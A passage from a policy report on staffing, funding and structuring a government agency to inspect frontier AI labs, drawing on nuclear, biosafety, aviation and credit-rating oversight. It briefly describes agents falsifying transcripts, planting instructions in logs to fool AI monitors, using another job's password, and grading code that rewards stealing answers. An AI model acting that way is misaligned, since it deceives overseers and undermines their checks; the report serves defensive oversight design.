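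It has also missed serious failures. In 2015 a commercial laboratory discovered that a supposedly dead sample of anthrax from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, could still grow. Dugway had been sending out such samples for more than a decade, and many other laboratories had received live spores. The site was registered and had locked rooms and cleared staff, but its method of killing the spores did not reliably work. The rules had left each laboratory to devise its own method. The government has since required laboratories to prove that their methods work.

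OpenAI's sandboxes failed in a similar way in July, after the company had tested them and believed that they worked.

Two years after the discovery at Dugway, the GAO found that the programme wasn't fully independent, because the two departments that run it also own laboratories it inspects, and that its inspections might not have focused on the riskiest work. An AI agency could also lack full independence if it sat inside a department that depended on the AI labs' models.

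### What an AI agency could borrow

Mitch and colleagues find three reasons why regimes like these exist: to protect a shared system from its weakest members, to prevent disasters that mostly hurt outsiders, and to guard the government's own data. The second reason best fits AI labs, as it does reactors and chemical plants. If someone steals a model and uses it for cyberattacks, most of the damage falls on people who never dealt with the lab, so the lab has too little reason to pay for preventing it. In the cases Mitch and colleagues studied, the government usually took charge when failure could endanger the public.

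A compulsory government scheme for AI gets the best rating of the options considered for security and compliance, and the worst for the burden on companies. These ratings are reasoned guesses about schemes that don't exist, so they aren't enough to decide which scheme to choose.

The nuclear mock attack is probably the most valuable individual feature. It transfers well because a lab can describe its likely attackers much as the NRC does, using RAND's five security levels as a guide and including its own AI agents. But the attacks would have to happen far more often than every three years, because a lab may rebuild its sandboxes in a week, while a reactor's fences and corridors hardly change between exercises.

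An agency could adopt the germ programme's idea of a short list of experiments that need approval first. Most training runs would go ahead without approval, and only a few, such as runs that reward agents for breaking into computers, would wait for a decision. Biologists have worked under such a list for years, which suggests that it need not halt research. But biology moves more slowly than AI, and a two-month wait that is a nuisance in a germ laboratory could make an AI lab lose its lead.

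Staff checks would transfer less fully. They make sense for the small group who can copy a frontier model's weights, but would be excessive if applied to everyone who writes code at an AI developer. Like the laboratories' own suitability reviews, they would have to continue after the first check. They would not cover AI agents, which may hold the same credentials as people.

Nuclear and chemical audits count stock, which can reveal a missing drum of chemicals. The same method would be misleading at an AI lab, because someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Biological labs have a similar problem, since someone can take a few cells from a culture and leave the rest growing. Inspectors at an AI lab would have to look at who had access and how much data left the building.

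SOC 2 and ISO 27001 let a company choose which of its systems the auditor examines. This suits those regimes because the company's customers can ask for a different scope or buy elsewhere. People who might be harmed by an AI lab's escaped agents have no contract with the lab, so they lack that leverage. The agency should therefore set the scope itself, starting with every system that holds a covered model or can reach one, including outside vendors' test ranges.

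Reinspection every three years would also be much too slow. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. Gomez and colleagues say that results about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, logging and access controls change more slowly, and the rules on who can stop a project change least. An agency could check sign-off procedures once a year, access and logging every quarter, and the containment of each new model before the lab lets it use tools.

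## What staff, expertise and money would the agency need?

The agency would need many specialists working year-round to check every lab quarterly and to run a containment check before each new model gets tools. For six labs, an illustrative estimate is 200 to 275 people and roughly $80 million to $125 million a year. Congress could afford that fairly easily. Hiring would be harder, because the labs want many of the same people and can pay them much more.

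### Who does what on an inspection

The mix of skills depends on how much of the auditing the agency does itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine high-risk industries, including aviation and medical software. Where officials examine a complex product themselves, a larger share of the staff are technical specialists. At the US Food and Drug Administration, specialists make up over 70 percent of auditing teams. Where officials mainly oversee private auditors, the agency can rely more on generalists. An agency that inspected research pipelines itself would probably need a larger share of specialists.

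Security engineers would do much of the routine work, comparing a lab's network settings and permission lists with its security plan and tracing every service that a sandbox can contact. Penetration testers would then try to break through the defences the engineers had approved.

The agency would need machine-learning engineers to read the training code, which can contain dangers that a security engineer wouldn't recognise. Suppose a grading program gives full marks whenever a secret answer appears in an agent's output, however the agent got it. Even on a perfectly configured network, the training run would reward the agent for stealing the answer. These engineers would also read agents' logs. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to test agents, told the Associated Press that older tests looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could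 miss a huge mistake along the way. Similarly, an agent may complete its coding task correctly after using another job's password at step 40 of 200.

Hardware specialists count the chips and check whether the electricity use fits the list of computing jobs. They may eventually have better tools, such as power meters that show what kind of work a data centre is doing. Fist and Khan report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that no technology for verifying how AI chips are used is mature yet, and that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people worldwide work on it. The agency would probably have to train most of these specialists itself.

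Insider-threat specialists assess who could steal or sabotage something without breaking in. They study unusual downloads, ask managers how they handle resentful employees, and check whether one person could both request and approve a copy of the model weights. Experience in a bank's fraud department might be as useful for this work as experience in AI.

Auditors choose the samples, make sure the evidence comes from records the lab didn't select, and write up each finding so a colleague could repeat the check. Lawyers decide whether a request falls within the agency's powers and handle documents the lab claims are privileged.

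The team also needs a few people with security clearances who can talk to the intelligence agencies. If the FBI knows that a foreign group is trying to recruit a lab's cluster administrators, these staff can direct the inspectors to those administrators' accounts without telling everyone why. Fist and Khan want the FBI, the National Security Agency and the CIA to cooperate more closely in tracking espionage against AI companies, which would give the cleared staff more information to pass on.

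### What governments have now

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government tester of AI models. It has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to a September 2026 column in Mint. The staff came from universities, safety organisations and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They mainly test models, so even this institute would need more people with expertise in computing clusters and physical facilities before it could certify a pipeline.

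The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, by the Commission's count. They work in fields ranging from research policy to law, and only some of them enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

The American centre, CAISI, is much smaller. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

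The centre has also lost two directors this year. In April the White House asked Collin Burns to resign. He had been in the job for four days, according to a letter from Khanna (2026) to the commerce secretary. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since.

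In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. That month, Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the spring and could not even communicate with other agencies. His account is hard to reconcile with the Hindustan Times story, in which the centre was still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies. The halt to publication is much better documented, and the Associated Press found that it was still in effect in November.

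The centre's independence is now in doubt too. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, the Associated Press said officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political staff could change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

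More money alone wouldn't solve these problems. A centre with 200 excellent inspectors could still lose its director in a week or be ordered to keep its findings quiet. A House committee approved a bill in June to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A permanent legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself protect its director.

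### Counting the staff

Several groups have proposed a much larger American centre. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has recommended 184 staff and $84 million a year. Fist and Khan, who work there, now consider this a minimum and want some of the staff to work inside the labs. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, suggested $50 million to $100 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes 80 to 150 technical staff and a yearly budget of $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set the centre up. These plans are mainly for a body that tests models and advises the government, not one that certifies labs.

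Stein and colleagues estimate that auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could take hundreds of staff. They based this on regulators' staff numbers in other industries, scaled to the American generative AI industry, then worth $25 billion a year. They call this a rough first estimate and accept that an industry's size may not match its need for audits. This is a serious weakness when there are so few companies, because their revenue could double without giving the agency any more of them to inspect.

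Another way to estimate staff is by the number of labs. If the agency assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of six labs, the size of the Federal Reserve's 2014 teams for the largest banks, it would need 90 to 120 people for those teams alone. The other numbers in this table are assumptions.

| Group | People | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Lab teams | 90–120 | Follow one lab each, all year |
| Authorised attackers | 20–30 | Run penetration tests at one or two labs at a time |
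| Test and software engineers | 20–30 | Plant violations, build inspection tools, check that the tools work |
| Hardware and secure computing | 10–15 | Check chip inventories; protect the agency's own machines |
| Standards and certificates | 15–20 | Revise the technical rules; decide on renewals without having worked at the lab |
| Lawyers and intelligence liaison | 15–20 | Settle disputes over access; pass on warnings |
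| Management and support | 30–40 | Hiring, clearances, budgets, travel |
| Total | 200–275 | |

The agency's total staff depends most on the size of the lab teams. METR has six people at Anthropic, and if six per lab were enough, the total would fall to between 146 and 191. But Stein and colleagues think that gathering the evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. A team of six would have to borrow people for a study that large, and could hardly watch the rest of the lab in the meantime. Bank examination teams are also an imperfect guide, because bank examiners don't have to read millions of agents' logs. If the law covered ten labs instead of six, teams of 15 to 20 per lab would bring the total to between 260 and 355.

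If the average salary is $200,000, pensions, health insurance and payroll taxes add 35 percent, and travel and office space add $40,000 a person, each employee would cost $310,000 a year. The whole staff would cost between $62 million and $85 million. Another $20 million to $40 million for computing, software and outside specialists brings the total to between $82 million and $125 million, or $410,000 to $455,000 per employee. As a rough check, the Institute for Progress's figures work out at about $457,000 per employee with everything included. At $310,000 a person, the American centre's current budget would pay for about 32 people and leave nothing for computing.

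Setting up the agency could cost more than running it for a year, mainly because of secure computing. The Federation of American Scientists' memo says a cluster for evaluating models might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than a lab uses for training. But if the cluster held copies of the labs' weights, it would have to withstand attacks by the most capable states, which is SL5 on RAND's security scale. The memo suggests a small, physically isolated facility for the most sensitive work and the Energy Department's computers for the rest. A certifying agency could avoid much of this expense by leaving the weights at the labs and running its tests there. It would still need well-protected machines for logs and inspectors' notes.

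### Hiring people the labs also want

An average salary of $200,000 would require special permission from Congress, because the general federal pay scale stops just below that. Labs can offer experienced researchers several times as much, including shares. Doubling the average salary to $400,000 would raise the agency's yearly budget to between $136 million and $200 million. Congress would probably resist paying the typical inspector that much, since it is the president's salary.

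The agency doesn't need to match the labs' salaries for every job. Stein and colleagues cite a salary of $122,000 for a cybersecurity analyst in the nuclear industry, and many auditors and lawyers would accept less than a lab researcher would. The shortage is mainly of people who can read frontier training code or break out of a modern sandbox. Paying 50 of these people $400,000 instead of $200,000 would add about $13.5 million a year, including benefits.

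Some good people will also accept lower pay. According to Mint, many of the British institute's technical staff took a pay cut to join. But the institute offers work on the newest models alongside other strong researchers, and an inspector who spends a month comparing permission lists may be harder to keep. The agency could let its engineers spend part of the year developing new tests, which would also keep their skills current.

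Ordinary federal hiring is slow, and the jobs pay badly. The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends "direct hire" authority, which lets an agency make an offer without the usual ranking of applicants, and appointments outside the standard civil service competition. It also suggests retention bonuses and the higher pay scales reserved for senior scientists and specialists.

Higher pay may not be enough if the job looks insecure. In October 2025 the administration laid off hundreds of Commerce Department employees, including some at NIST, before a judge temporarily blocked the dismissals. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports a total of about 600 according to a budget office filing, and closer to 440 according to a department official. Someone thinking of leaving a lab for the government would also remember what happened to Burns. If the Washington Post's account is right, he lost the job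 because of his experience at Anthropic, which is the kind of experience that would make an inspector useful. A better rule would require recruits to sell their shares in AI companies and keep them off work involving their former employer for, say, two years.

Secondments could fill some staffing gaps. The BRIDGE AI Act, a House bill from November, would set up a pilot programme to bring specialists from national laboratories, universities and private companies into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. An AI inspectorate could use a similar programme, but staff on loan from one of the six labs it inspects would expect to return there, and the other five are that lab's competitors. They could still train inspectors and help to write tests without seeing any lab's confidential records.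 Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of approved experts with contracts already in place, whom an agency could call on when its work suddenly increases.

Requiring security clearances would further reduce the number of people the agency could hire. Stein and colleagues suggest requiring them for auditors who look inside highly capable models. Representative Josh Gottheimer, whose bill would have the National Security Agency review models, says that outside testing organisations lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. But a high-level clearance can take many months and normally requires American citizenship, which would exclude many talented researchers from other countries. The agency could limit clearances to staff who handle intelligence, plan attacks or work directly with weights. New recruits could start on less sensitive work while they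 wait for clearance.

The rules on leaving the agency involve a similar trade-off. American law already bars a bank's senior examiners from working for that bank for a year after they leave the government. AI changes fast enough that an inspector's confidential knowledge would be largely out of date after a year, but a ban that short may not remove the temptation to please a future employer. Wills's proposal of several years would reduce that temptation more. But if the ban covered all six labs, it would keep engineers out of most of the best jobs in the field, and many would never apply to the agency.

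One compromise is to bar departing inspectors for two years from joining any lab they personally examined, and to pay them for the first year. If ten people a year left under this rule, their salaries and benefits would cost about $2.7 million a year. That expense is a smaller problem than losing good applicants or having inspectors who go easy on a lab. The agency would need an accurate record of who examined which lab, especially for attackers and other specialists who move between labs.

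### Who should pay?

If Congress funded the agency each year, inspections would depend on budget fights unrelated to AI. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter of 20 November, described federal spending talks as stalled three weeks before an 11 December deadline, and a shutdown as a growing possibility. A shutdown could send many inspectors home while the labs kept training models.

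The alternative is to charge the labs. If six labs split a $125 million budget equally, each would pay about $21 million a year. That is around 2 percent of Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative $1 billion threshold, and a much smaller share of what the biggest labs spend. It might be fairer for each lab to pay for its own team, at roughly $5 million to $6 million, and for the labs to divide the rest according to how much computing power each uses for research. Taxpayers would have to cover the set-up costs, because the agency needs staff and secure machines before it can start charging labs.

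An agency funded by fees is still exposed to a government shutdown if Congress must approve its spending. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, but still needs that approval. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency can spend what it collects from banks without a yearly vote. Congress would give up some control by funding an AI agency the same way, and may not want to do that for a new regulator with powers to enter private companies.

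Relying on six payers is risky as well. If two labs merged or one went out of business, the agency could lose a sixth of its income in a year, so it would need a reserve. A lab that pays $21 million might expect to be treated as a customer. Fixing the fee by law and charging it whether or not the lab passes would weaken that expectation. The agency should not be able to raise its own income by ordering extra inspections, so it could pay for those from the reserve unless a serious failure by the lab had made them necessary.

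### Could AI do some of the inspecting?

People can't read all the records that a lab produces. Larkmoor, the invented lab, had 2.4 million agent sessions in one quarter. At 20 minutes each, checking all of them would take 800,000 hours, or nearly 1,800 people working full-time for those three months. Software has to screen the records first and select the ones a person should see.

AI tools could also compare every account on a cluster with the list of current employees, or search thousands of changes to training code for any that weaken a monitor. These tasks suit AI tools because an inspector can check the results against the original records. The tools are less suited to judging whether an employee's explanation is believable or whether a lab had a good reason to dismiss an alert. A person should make those judgements and sign the certificate.

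Even a good tool can create too much work for inspectors. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of Larkmoor's harmless sessions, they would have to review about 24,000 false alarms a quarter. That would take 8,000 hours and occupy about 18 people, or an entire lab team. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, two people could do the work. But a tool that raises fewer alarms may also miss more real violations, so the agency has to measure both error rates.

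Engineers could test the tool by mixing known violations into copies of real logs and counting how many it finds. Some violations should come from actual incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face, and others from the agency's own attackers, who would try to invent ones that the tool's designers hadn't expected. The agency should repeat the test whenever it updates the tool or a lab starts using a more capable model.

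Agents can mislead a tool that reads their logs. An agent might write a note in its log instructing any AI reader to treat the session as safe, and some language models would obey it. This kind of attack is well known, and agents have already falsified parts of some transcripts that METR studied. The test set should therefore include logs with false entries and hidden instructions.

The agency would also need to choose carefully whose model reads the logs. METR relied on one that had taken part in the attack METR was investigating. The agency could use a model from a different company, but sending one lab's logs to a rival's servers would give away trade secrets, so it would need to run the model on isolated machines at the lab or at its own offices. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would make this easier, though they may be less capable than the agents whose work they check.

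Using two different models to review sessions would reduce the number of missed violations. If each missed 5 percent and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05). In a case with 700 bad sessions, one model would miss about 35 and the pair would miss about two. Real models learn from much of the same data and probably share some blind spots, so the improvement would be smaller. People would still need to read some of the sessions that both models had cleared, some chosen at random and others because the agent had unusual permissions.

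The 20 to 30 test and software engineers in the table would do much of this checking. AI tools would let the agency examine far more of a lab's records than people could read, but they probably wouldn't greatly reduce the number of employees it needs.

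## Should the inspectors be civil servants or private auditors?

A government that can't hire enough specialists could leave some or all of the inspecting to private assessors. There are four main ways to divide the work.

Officials could handle the whole process themselves, from inspecting the lab to issuing the certificate. They could instead issue the certificate based on an accredited assessor's report, much as FedRAMP does for cloud services. An industry body could write the standard and certify labs against it. Or each lab could hire an auditor for its own purposes, with no public certificate.

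The differences matter most when an inspector finds something bad, such as Larkmoor's unlogged servers. If the inspector is an official, the agency knows at once. An assessor would describe the servers in a report that the agency reads later, and an industry body might settle the matter among its members. If Larkmoor hired the auditor privately, perhaps only its own managers would know.

### RAND's ratings

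Mitch and colleagues rate four options for AI security that roughly match these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Nearest option in the RAND study | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials inspect and certify | Compulsory federal standards (SAFE-AI) | High | High | High |
| Officials certify on an assessor's report | Authorisation to supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
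| An industry body certifies | Voluntary certification by a consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Labs hire auditors, with no public certificate | Self-regulation, with some government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and draw on case studies, interviews and earlier research.

They also mix two questions, who inspects and whether the lab has a choice. The first option is the only one that binds every high-risk developer and the only one in which officials carry out the audits. Most of the reasons Mitch and colleagues give for its high scores, such as legal authority and broad coverage, relate to its being compulsory. The second option scores lower largely because a lab can escape it by giving up federal business. A compulsory scheme with private assessors, which is roughly what the FRONTIER Act would create for the largest labs, isn't among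 the four. It would probably do well on compliance, but its security rating would depend on whether the assessors were competent and honest.

Mitch and colleagues think companies may follow rules more sincerely when they helped write them, an advantage of industry certification that the scores don't measure.

### The case for private assessors

Dean Ball has argued for private assessors for longer than most. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify labs that opt in. Certified labs would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. By June 2026, writing in Hyperdimensional, Ball was also open to making certificates compulsory for the largest labs.

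Ball's main argument is that the work needs exceptional technical experts, who expect salaries far above government scales, large amounts of computing power at short notice, and freedom in how they work. Procurement and employment law often forbids agencies to offer these things. Ball also expects auditing to need many new methods, such as continuous audits run partly by AI, and he doesn't associate government agencies with that kind of innovation. Foreign regulators might accept a private body's findings more readily than those of an arm of the US government, which would spare labs some duplicate checks. Government would license the assessors, and different ones could specialise in cyber risks, biological risks and the automation of AI research.

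Brundage and colleagues add that a large and varied pool of auditors would try different methods, so one organisation's blind spot would do less damage. They would have a non-profit "auditor of auditors" oversee these auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The non-profit could pay more than a government agency, yet it would have the authority to revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. Government would approve its standards.

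An article in Fortune (2026) argues that a market for verification would build some expertise in frontier AI safety outside the labs, where most of it is now concentrated. The article says this market could also make insurance possible, because insurers have no trusted outsider to tell them how likely a catastrophe is.

Ball's views are not independent of the auditing paper, which he co-wrote with many others. In June 2026 he also disclosed ties to Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), and an upcoming job at OpenAI, which would be one of the assessors' clients. States have begun to try using IVOs. Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 setting up a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help AI companies in court.

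The argument about pay is strong. The one about computing power is weaker for a pipeline certificate, because inspectors would run most of their tests on the lab's own machines. Competition is the most doubtful benefit. It improves accuracy when buyers want accuracy, as a hospital does when it buys a scanner. But a lab hiring an assessor mostly wants to pass, so assessors competing for its business have a reason to be lenient.

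### The case for officials

In the industries Stein and colleagues compared, public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, checking is difficult and the information is sensitive, as with security checks on nuclear plants and safety checks on airliners. They don't argue that officials should do all the auditing.

They apply this to AI by splitting the work. Officials, or experts they appoint, should be directly involved in the most critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle simpler tests, checks of a company's governance, and security audits, except for security audits that expose information that could harm the public if it leaked.

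A pipeline inspection includes both kinds of work. A private firm could check who signs off on training runs, or whether departed staff still have accounts. A test of whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights would produce something close to instructions for stealing them, so officials should probably run it. Because the study describes who audits in each industry but doesn't measure how well they do it, it is better evidence of what governments have found workable than of what works best.

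Civil servants have other advantages that a contract can't give private auditors. A statute can let them enter a building when the owner objects. They can receive classified warnings and use them to decide where to look. They also don't depend on the lab to rehire them the next year.

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, makes a similar case for having CAISI vet models before release. Sexton argues that everyone would understand the roles and that CAISI could get classified information more easily than a private firm, but concedes two serious drawbacks. Frontier models appear every few months, while an agency like the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. Giving the executive branch power over releases also invites political interference.

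The second drawback has already occurred. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, worldwide. According to Sexton, no systematic evaluation had found the model more dangerous than its rivals. Another company had discovered a way around its safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

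Sexton thinks IVOs might shield decisions from political pressure, but that protection looks weak. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor only reports the danger, and the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, decides whether to stop the lab. The memo doesn't favor either route, and it warns that assessors paid by the labs could approve them without real scrutiny.

### What happened when Boeing checked for the regulator

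In aviation, the United States went further than any of these proposals by letting a manufacturer's employees act for the regulator. In 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave Boeing's airliner division broad powers under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. According to AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification*, Boeing staff would oversee tests and help to certify new designs on the FAA's behalf, while a dedicated FAA office reviewed Boeing's reports and audited its inspections. Boeing staff could also issue the airworthiness certificate that each aircraft needs before delivery. The staff who did this work were meant to be independent within the company, but Boeing paid their salaries.

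Crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA engineers who had to approve the design did not know. Officials who depend on a company's account of a system can approve it based on an outdated description. An agency that certifies AI developers could make the same mistake if a developer gave its AI agents new permissions after the assessor had finished.

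In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787, because of poor production quality. A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the people in Boeing's unit and forbids Boeing's managers from interfering with their work.

The Senate Commerce Committee published a letter citing reports by the Transportation Department's inspector general, an expert panel and a whistleblower inquiry that these employees still faced undue pressure. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) contains 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone.

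Taking back the final sign-off didn't prevent the next failure. On 5 January 2024 a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. The inspector general's office noted that Boeing had delivered the aircraft at the end of October 2023 (DOT OIG, 2024). By then FAA staff had been issuing the MAX certificates themselves for about four years. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. The bolts would have been behind the cabin wall, where someone inspecting a finished aircraft could not easily have seen them.

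The FAA then cautiously began to share the work with Boeing. From September 2025, the two issued certificates in alternating weeks, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*. An eight-month review found that they produced comparable results, and Boeing regained full power to issue them on 20 July 2026, AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports. The FAA said its inspectors would spend more of their time looking for problems earlier in production.

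Boeing's unit had a stronger conflict of interest than an outside assessor would, because an assessor's staff don't work for the lab. The crashes are good evidence against letting a lab's own safety team certify its work on the government's behalf. The door panel failure shows that government inspectors also miss problems when they inspect the wrong stage of the process.

### What happened when issuers paid for their ratings

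Credit-rating agencies are closer to the assessors that labs would hire. These outside firms grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for the grades, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

Moody's was already charging issuers in the early 1970s, but Standard & Poor's didn't start until 1974, which lets researchers compare the two. In a 2012 paper, John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie studied bonds that both firms had graded. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than Standard & Poor's grades for the same bonds. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its grades rose and the gap disappeared. The rise was concentrated in bonds with the greatest conflicts of interest, such as those likely to bring in large fees.

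The consequences were much worse in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks were bundling home loans into securities that many investors would buy only with a top grade. A bank could show a deal to several rating agencies and hire whichever one offered the best rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its highest grade in 2006 were later downgraded. Being paid by the banks wasn't the only cause, because the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country.

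But the two causes may have reinforced each other. When nobody can prove what the right grade is, a generous one is easy to defend. AI assessors would often be unable to prove the right answer, for example on whether a new sandbox will hold a more capable model. Like the rating agencies, they would also rely on a few very large clients who returned every year.

### Making private assessors more independent

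The simplest remedy is to have the agency assign an assessor to each lab. Unusually good evidence for this comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013 and Stein and colleagues cite. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

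The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assignment alone achieved. Chimney smoke is also much easier to remeasure than a lab's safeguards. Even so, no other evidence is as directly relevant to the remedies people propose for AI.

In 2010 the Senate voted for a similar reform of credit ratings, in which a board would assign rating agencies to mortgage securities and related products. The final law ordered a study first, and regulators never set up the system. Issuers still choose and pay most of their raters. An AI law should probably assign assessors to labs from the start, because this will be harder to add once they have grown comfortable with each other.

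Labs could pay into a common fund instead of paying assessors directly, and the agency would use the fund to pay every assessor at a set rate. Brundage and colleagues also considered levies on the industry and payments from large business customers or insurers. They found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and recommended none of them, but they wanted progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026.

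The Institute for Law & AI prefers requiring labs to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to want an honest assessment. This works less well for the largest disasters. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, a $50 billion accident is no worse for the insurer than a $1 billion one. Insurers would also need trustworthy inspections before they could set a price, so insurance can't replace the first round of inspections.

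Rotating assessors every few years limits how friendly they become with a lab, and each new one may notice what the last one missed. But it also exposes each lab's secrets to more assessors. If three firms each inspected two of six labs and moved to a new pair every three years, every firm would have worked inside all six by the seventh year.

An assessor that could lose a lawsuit over a careless report would have good reason to be thorough. But Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors have far less money than labs, and may refuse the riskiest clients if one mistake could ruin them. A lab might also sue over a finding it disliked. They suggest legal protection for assessors who follow good practice, as long as either the lab or the assessor remains responsible for harm. They also cite research which found that financial audit results improved when the lead auditor had to sign the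 findings personally.

Officials could redo a random tenth of an assessor's checks. If the assessor had gone easy on 20 checks, the chance that officials would repeat at least one of them is about 88 percent (1 − 0.9^20), but if it had gone easy on only one, the chance is 10 percent. Officials should therefore always repeat the few checks that matter most, such as whether a sandbox can reach the internet, and choose the rest at random. They should do this at every lab, because they can't compare results across six labs with six different pipelines the way the FAA could compare its results with Boeing's across many nearly identical aircraft.

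### A market with six clients

Governments usually turn to private assessors because there are too many companies for officials to visit. Khan doubts that this applies to AI, because there are only about five frontier labs. She argues that a government team might be faster to set up and easier to keep independent than a new industry of certified assessors.

Having so few clients also makes it hard for an auditor to be independent. In other fields, as Brundage and colleagues note, an auditor typically counts as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. If one firm inspected all six labs for equal fees and had no other business, each lab would provide about 17 percent. No firm that worked only for frontier labs could meet either limit, and if several firms divided the labs among themselves, each would depend even more on its clients. Brundage and colleagues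 accept that AI may need a higher limit.

If a lab paid its assessor $5 million a year, the assessor would need a total income of at least $33 million to keep the lab's share within 15 percent. A big accounting or consulting firm could easily meet that limit, but it may also sell AI services alongside the labs, as Accenture does with Anthropic. The small specialists that understand frontier models best would struggle to meet it. Charitable funding reduces their need for fees, but they would still depend on the lab's goodwill for access unless the law guaranteed it.

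With about half a dozen labs to inspect, then, there is little reason for a private market in which each lab picks its own assessor. It would be better for officials to lead the inspections and sign the certificates, and for the agency to hire outside specialists for the parts its own staff can't do. Labs would fund this through their fees but have no say in who inspected them. The agency could pay contractors more than civil servants earn, which would address much of Ball's concern about salaries.

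The assessor would then have a different client to please. After the Fable 5 directive, a contractor could reasonably fear that a report embarrassing the White House might lose it future work. Multi-year contracts would help, as would a rule that every assessor's signed findings go to the lab, the agency and the relevant committees of Congress on the same day. A minister could still overrule the findings, but the lab and Congress would already have them.

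The case for using private auditors would be stronger if the number of inspections grew. Khan accepts that the number might grow as labs produce more versions of their models and use more of them internally, and she considers a mix of public and private inspectors reasonable in that case. A law that covered 60 developers instead of six would give private assessors enough clients to survive losing one, and it would require far more visits than officials could make themselves.

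## What happens when a lab fails, and what limits the agency's power?

Most labs that failed an inspection would probably receive a list of problems to fix. In the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, regulators used penalties mainly as a threat and saved them for serious, repeated or wilful violations. An AI agency would still need penalties that labs took seriously and firm limits on how officials could use them.

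### From repair plan to suspension

Under SAFE-AI, the hypothetical federal regime that Mitch and colleagues designed, the response to a lab's failure begins with a corrective plan that lists each fault and sets a deadline. The lab and the agency meet online every month to check progress, and a lab that completes the plan pays no penalty.

The agency fines a lab that doesn't comply. Fines start at $100,000 for lapses such as a late incident report and at $10 million for a systemic failure, with perhaps another $5 million for each day the fault remains. After repeated or severe violations, the agency can halt training or deployment. It can also name the lab in an annual blacklist.

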